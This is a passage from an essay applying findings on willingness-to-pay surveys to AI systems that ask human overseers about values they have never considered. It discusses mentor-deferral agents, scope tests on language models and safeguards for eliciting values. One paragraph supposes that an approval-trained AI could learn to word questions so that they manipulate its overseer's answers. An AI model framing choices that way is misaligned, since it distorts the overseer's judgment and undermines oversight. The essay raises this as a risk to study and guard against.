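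A fair price can still be useful to a council that has to set a tax, and it suits people who answer as citizens. The danger is mixing fair prices with what households would pay themselves, without noticing. One participant in the goose study said he had given what he considered a fair amount for everyone to pay, although the question had asked about his own household.

Discussion also gives some people influence over others. MacMillan and colleagues worry about dominant members, people who dislike disagreeing and people who take extreme positions to stand out. They detected no difference between their groups, but with only four to eight people in each, a statistical test could miss a large difference. The moderator has more influence than any member because she answers the factual questions and steers the talk. The OECD cites an experiment by Alpizar and colleagues in which people gave 25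 per cent more to a public good when they stated their contributions in public. A secret ballot removes that pressure, but not the effect of what the moderator said earlier.

Agreement within a group also does not show that the group has found the right figure. Ariely and colleagues had groups of six to eight students bid against each other for payment to listen to the noise, with all the bids written on a board. Some groups had first considered 10 cents and others a dollar. Over nine rounds, bids moved closer together within each group, but the gap between the two sets of groups did not narrow. Groups that started from 10 cents earned an average of 8 cents per noise, and those that started from a dollar earned 59 cents. Students could see that the others in their group broadly agreed with them, but could not know that they had all started from the same arbitrary number. Researchers who want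 to rely on a group's price should therefore run several groups with different moderators and opening figures, and check whether they reach similar prices.

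## AI systems that ask an overseer about values no one has yet considered

An AI system that manages a wetland or plans a building project will sometimes affect things its designers never thought about. One proposal is for it to then ask an overseer, a human whose judgment it follows or learns to predict. The overseer may never have thought about the matter either, so she is in much the same position as a shopper in Georgia answering a survey about ducks in oil ponds.

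### Deferring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out a mathematical version of this proposal. They start from the problem that nobody can list every bad outcome in advance, so nobody can program an agent to avoid them all. Their agent keeps many models of how the world might work and updates the probability of each as it learns. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a set share of the probability, say 95 per cent, and looks for the plan with the best worst case among them. If V(π, ν) is the reward that plan π would earn in world-model ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, the best worst case is

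Y = max over π of [min over ν of V(π, ν)]

An agent like this avoids anything new, because in at least one plausible model the new thing usually ends badly. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the reward X that the mentor would earn if both were right. The mentor chooses the action if

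X > Y + Z

where Z is a random positive number, or if Y is zero. Suppose Y is 0.4, X is 0.7 and Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with a probability of 15 per cent.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor would, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. The guarantee covers only events that its models can represent, and it doesn't stop the mentor from causing them. The full calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

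Later work examined how often such an agent needs help. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in each round has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that an agent must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) obtains a similar result for settings where some actions cannot be undone, by letting the agent apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. It shows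 that if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out when it should act.

### Whether there is an answer to find

Cohen and Hutter assume that the mentor has a policy, which gives the probability of each action after any possible history, including histories no human has lived through. They also assume that one of the agent's models of the mentor is correct. The first assumption is mathematically harmless. A mentor whose choices depend on how the agent describes the situation still has a policy, because the description is part of the history. The mentor also chooses only actions, while the agent's rewards come from elsewhere. The survey evidence therefore doesn't refute their theorems.

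An AI that treats the overseer's reply as evidence of what matters to her assumes that she had an answer before anyone asked. She would say something in response to any wording of a question about a good, and a capable enough AI could predict what she would say. But to learn what the good is worth to her, the AI needs her answer to be the same for every reasonable wording. If her answers vary with the wording, predicting them better doesn't help. An AI that predicted every answer to the bird survey perfectly would be no closer to knowing what a bird is worth.

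This objection is an inference from the survey evidence, but researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, have made a related point. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. An AI that learns which option a person prefers but not why is unlikely to extend her preferences to new options in ways she would endorse. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that conversations with an AI can shape preferences. If so, a high rate of user satisfaction doesn't show whether a system respects people or has changed what they want.

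Developers already expect their models to handle such cases. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand people's values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations while staying faithful to human intent.

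Under the new Spec, a model should also help users reflect, but should not treat a prediction of what they might eventually decide as a decision they have already made, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. One example is a user who might regret sending an angry email.

Most people know what it is like to regret an email, so a model has a good basis for predicting how this user will feel. It has no such basis for predicting what she will think about a good she has never heard of, and her decision may depend on how the model explains it. OpenAI's rule is sensible in both cases. Its stated reason is that a model undermines a person's agency when it privately decides what they really want. The survey evidence suggests another reason, that there may be no single decision to predict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new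 examples have obvious answers and so do not show a model what to do in difficult cases. Most questions about unfamiliar goods would be difficult in this sense.

### What an AI would learn from the bird survey

Suppose an AI's overseer answers like the average shopper in the survey on birds in oil ponds. The AI asks her one question and divides her answer by the number of birds:

| Birds in the question | Stated WTP | Inferred value per bird |
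|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $0.04 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $0.0039 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $0.00044 |

The highest value per bird is 91 times the lowest, only because the number of birds in the question changed. Chance can explain little of this, since the ratio would still be about 68 even if the true difference in WTP were at the top of its margin of error. Suppose the AI considers a plan that would cost each household $1 and save 1,000 birds. If it had asked about 2,000 birds, it would value the plan at $40 and go ahead, but if it had asked about 200,000, it would value the plan at 44 cents and reject it.

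A more careful AI would ask about both numbers, fit a curve, and conclude that the first 2,000 birds are worth $80 and the next 198,000 only $8 in total, or about 0.004 cents each. This objective is consistent, but it would make the AI almost indifferent to the deaths of 198,000 birds. That would be a serious mistake if the overseer had pictured one oiled bird or offered a fair share of the cost of netting. The AI could also get a total of $8,000 instead of $88 if it asked about 100 groups of ponds separately, with 2,000 birds in each, and she answered $80 every time.

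Embedding would distort how the AI weighs goods against each other. An AI that asked the people in the Vancouver survey only about rescue equipment would infer a value of $123. If it first asked about all environmental services and then narrowed the question, it would infer $14. If the equipment cost $50 per household, the AI would buy it in the first case but not in the second. An AI that asks about new goods one at a time, as they come up in its work, would probably overvalue each in the same way.

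Refusals could do the most damage. In the bird survey, other people's answers limited the effect of counting refusals as zeros, but with a single overseer there are no other answers to offset a refusal. If she refuses to put a price on a species and the software records a zero, the AI will accept the species' extinction for a gain of one cent. Leaving the answer out has the same effect, because an AI gives no weight to something missing from its objective. If the software records an infinite value instead, the AI will sacrifice everything else for the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction.

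These calculations from survey data show what could happen if an AI took each answer at face value. Nobody has observed an AI making these mistakes in the surveys described here.

### How far the comparison holds

Unlike a shopper answering a ten-minute questionnaire, an overseer may be an expert who knows whether 200,000 birds is a large share of the population. Her expertise helps with such facts, but perhaps less with deciding what to give up to protect the birds. In the Norwegian coral workshops, participants who had learned most about the reefs were, if anything, less likely to consider the cost.

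The overseer is responsible for the result and can take longer to decide than a survey respondent. This probably helps, since people who spend their own money on orange juice are less inconsistent than people who answer surveys about remote coasts, though the difference in goods may explain some of the gap. Answering many questions should teach her how the AI's questions work, but it may also lead her to keep her later answers consistent with an arbitrary first one, as happened in the experiments on coherent arbitrariness.

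An overseer's greatest advantage over respondents to the bird survey is that she may see the results of her answer. The respondents never found out whether netting saved any ducks, but she can visit the ponds a year later and change her mind. This gives her some of the experience that makes ordinary goods familiar, provided that the effects are visible and the AI can still change course.

Other differences make her position worse. Like survey researchers, the AI chooses the wording, the order of the questions and what to leave out. But survey researchers often publish their questionnaires, and their opponents can reanalyse the answers. An AI can write a new question in seconds, and perhaps only the overseer will ever read it. If its training rewards approved plans, it may learn to use whatever wording gets approval, even if nobody intended it to manipulate anyone. For example, it could describe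 a harm as a share of a large population and a benefit as an absolute number.

A survey averages the answers of hundreds of people, so their individual quirks partly cancel out, whereas an AI that asks a single overseer includes her quirks in its objective. She also remembers what the AI has already asked, so asking her about several quantities is only an internal scope test. The harder external test requires several overseers who have not seen each other's questions.

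The AI's questions may also be much stranger than any in the surveys. Survey respondents asked about birds have all seen one, but an overseer asked how much it matters to disturb microbes on another planet has very little to compare them with. A survey also usually informs one decision, whereas an AI may apply an answer to thousands of later ones without asking again. An overseer is probably a better source of values than a survey respondent for familiar choices with visible results, but she may well be a worse one for a strange question that the AI asks only once.

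### Scope tests on language models

A language model may answer in a person's place, to give advice or to predict what she would say. Researchers have begun to test such answers with methods from contingent valuation. Alexander and Kling (2026) point out in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that economists have spent decades judging answers that nobody can check against a true value, and that many questions people ask language models have answers of this kind.

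Alexander and Kling gave six models a survey on water quality that Vossler and colleagues had used with American households. Each model had to advise a family of four whether to vote for a cleaner-water policy that would cost the family between $20 and $3,000 a year in tax for five years. The policies covered the family's own watershed, a distant one of the same size, or a whole region about 25 times larger that included the family's own. They collected 16,200 votes, each from a fresh prompt, so a model could not compare its answers as a person can in an internal test.

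In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 advised a family earning $75,000 to vote yes every time, even at $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini recommended a yes in 87 per cent of cases at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price for the distant watershed but hardly at all for the family's own. In five of eight comparisons, their advice implied a lower value for the whole region than for the single watershed inside it, but only one of these differences was statistically significant.

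The two newest models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score. The table gives estimates for a family earning $75,000 and a policy that improves water quality by one level. The elasticities follow from the estimates and the 25-fold difference in size.

| | Own watershed | Whole region | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
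| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $2,066 | 0.08 |
| Human respondents | $316 | $300 | −0.02 |

Families may care mostly about their own water, so a low elasticity is not necessarily a mistake. The human figures are also only roughly comparable, because respondents' watersheds varied in size. Still, the models that pass the scope test respond to scope nearly as weakly as people do in the surveys that critics of contingent valuation attack. These models also gave much higher values than people did, on average about four times as high for Sonnet 5 and six times as high for Terra.

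The form of the question also affected the answers. When Alexander and Kling asked for the highest acceptable tax, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had recommended voting yes at $3,000. Letting the models reason before naming a figure multiplied Haiku's answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

Alexander and Kling stress that consistent answers are not necessarily correct. A model could pass scope tests by applying a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income, or because its training data described them. If a person has no settled value for a good, a model that predicts the same figure for her every time may make it look as if she has one.

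Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* that wording can easily change the values a model acts on, though they did not vary quantity. They asked models to choose between hotel rooms for a user and calculated the implied WTP for each feature. Llama 3.3 70B valued access to the hotel club at HK$1,874 a night, while real guests in a survey valued it at HK$437. When the researchers removed a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails, Llama's value fell to HK$864. Showing the models three earlier choices of the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6 to 10.

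Learning from past choices is reasonable, because they are evidence of what the user likes. The effect of the shorter description is more worrying, because it suggests that whoever writes the longest description can influence the choice. Hotel rooms are familiar goods, and the models' training data includes plenty of prices for them. Wording might matter at least as much for goods with no prices in the training data, though this study does not test that.

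### Ties, gaps and refusals

Developers often train models on human comparisons: people see two options and say which is better, and the software infers a score for each. A common model of these choices, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe and criticise, gives

P(choose A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[U(A) − U(B)]))

where U is the inferred score and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. If people choose A half the time, the model concludes that A and B are equally good.

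People may split evenly, or choose at random, because they cannot compare the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, meaning that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Suppose an overseer cannot say whether she would give up a rare beetle species for $10 million of public money, and still cannot say when the offer rises to $20 million, although she is sure that $20 million is better than $10 million. Software that records both answers as ties assigns the species a value of exactly $10 million and also exactly $20 million. Forcing her to choose would only hide this contradiction.

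A person who refuses a trade because of a protected value has given an answer. If the software records her refusal as a tie, it treats the species as worth whatever sum the question mentioned. A record of her answers should therefore distinguish between "equally good", "I can't compare them", "I won't trade them" and "I need to know more". This follows the federal panel's advice to ask people why they chose "no answer", but applying that advice to AI training data is an inference from the survey evidence.

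The opposite error is to treat a person's strong preference as an absolute rule. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheapest room every time. Its choices fitted a lexicographic preference for money, so the researchers could not calculate willingness to pay for any feature. They point out that even travellers on a budget may pay a little extra for comfort.

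### Safeguards for an AI's questions

An AI can ask about several quantities and keep the whole range of values the answers imply. Alexander and Kling test language models by repeating questions and varying their scale and format, and developers could check human overseers the same way. In the bird example, the range runs from 0.044 cents to 4 cents per bird. A plan that costs a household less than 0.044 cents per bird is worthwhile at any value in the range, and one that costs more than 4 cents is worthwhile at none. The plan to spend $1 on 1,000 birds costs 0.1 cents per bird, so the decision depends on which question the AI asked. The AI should tell the overseer this instead of picking a figure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interval-valued utilities, which would suit this approach because they store a range instead of a single score.

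A range is useful only if the questions that produced it were reasonably varied. An AI that chooses all the quantities could narrow the range or control where it falls. Someone other than the AI should therefore choose some of the questions, and the developer should keep a record of all of them.

The adding-up test can show when answers should not be added together. The AI could ask one overseer about saving 2,000 birds, another about saving the remaining 198,000 once the first group is safe and paid for, and a third about saving all 200,000. If their answers are $80, $80 and $88, the first two add up to $160 rather than $88, so the AI should not add values from separate questions. Overseers differ in their tastes, so the AI would need to ask many of them to get a reliable result. Shoppers also fail adding-up tests with ordinary goods, so the AI should treat a failure as a reason to be cautious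 about the overseers' answers but not to ignore them. It should not adjust the answers until they add up, because this would hide the inconsistency without fixing its cause.

It is easy to offer "no answer" as an option, but the AI then has to decide what a missing answer means. In the Alaskan experiment, most of the people who chose not to vote seem to have been potential opponents. If overseers behave similarly, an AI that ignores missing answers will overestimate support for its plans. For an action that could do serious harm, it is safer to treat "no answer" as a lack of permission.

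An AI could avoid some of the worst errors by recording an overseer's reasons for her answers. If she explains that $80 is her fair share of the netting, the AI should not divide it by the number of birds. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize utility functions for storing no reasons for a trade-off. In the model they propose, people judge the options by each value separately, weigh those judgments against each other where they can, and then choose. An AI that kept a record of these steps could see that an overseer cares about suffering and about species but has never weighed one against the other. Her reasons may be incomplete or invented afterwards, so the AI should use them to ask better questions, not treat them as proof of what she values.

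The best protection against a badly formed value is to avoid making permanent decisions based on it. The AI could cover a few ponds with netting, count the birds and show the overseer how the netting looks before covering the rest. Her later answers would rest on some experience. The work on mentors also supports caution, since Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids unprecedented events and Plaut's abstains when a situation looks unfamiliar.

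However, the effects of waiting can be irreversible. If a species is already dying out, it may go extinct while nothing is done, so an AI that asks for more time has in effect made a choice. A safe holding action, such as a captive breeding programme, may be more useful than a better estimate of the overseer's willingness to pay. If there is no such action, the people responsible have to decide openly, and the AI should not present their choice as a value it discovered.
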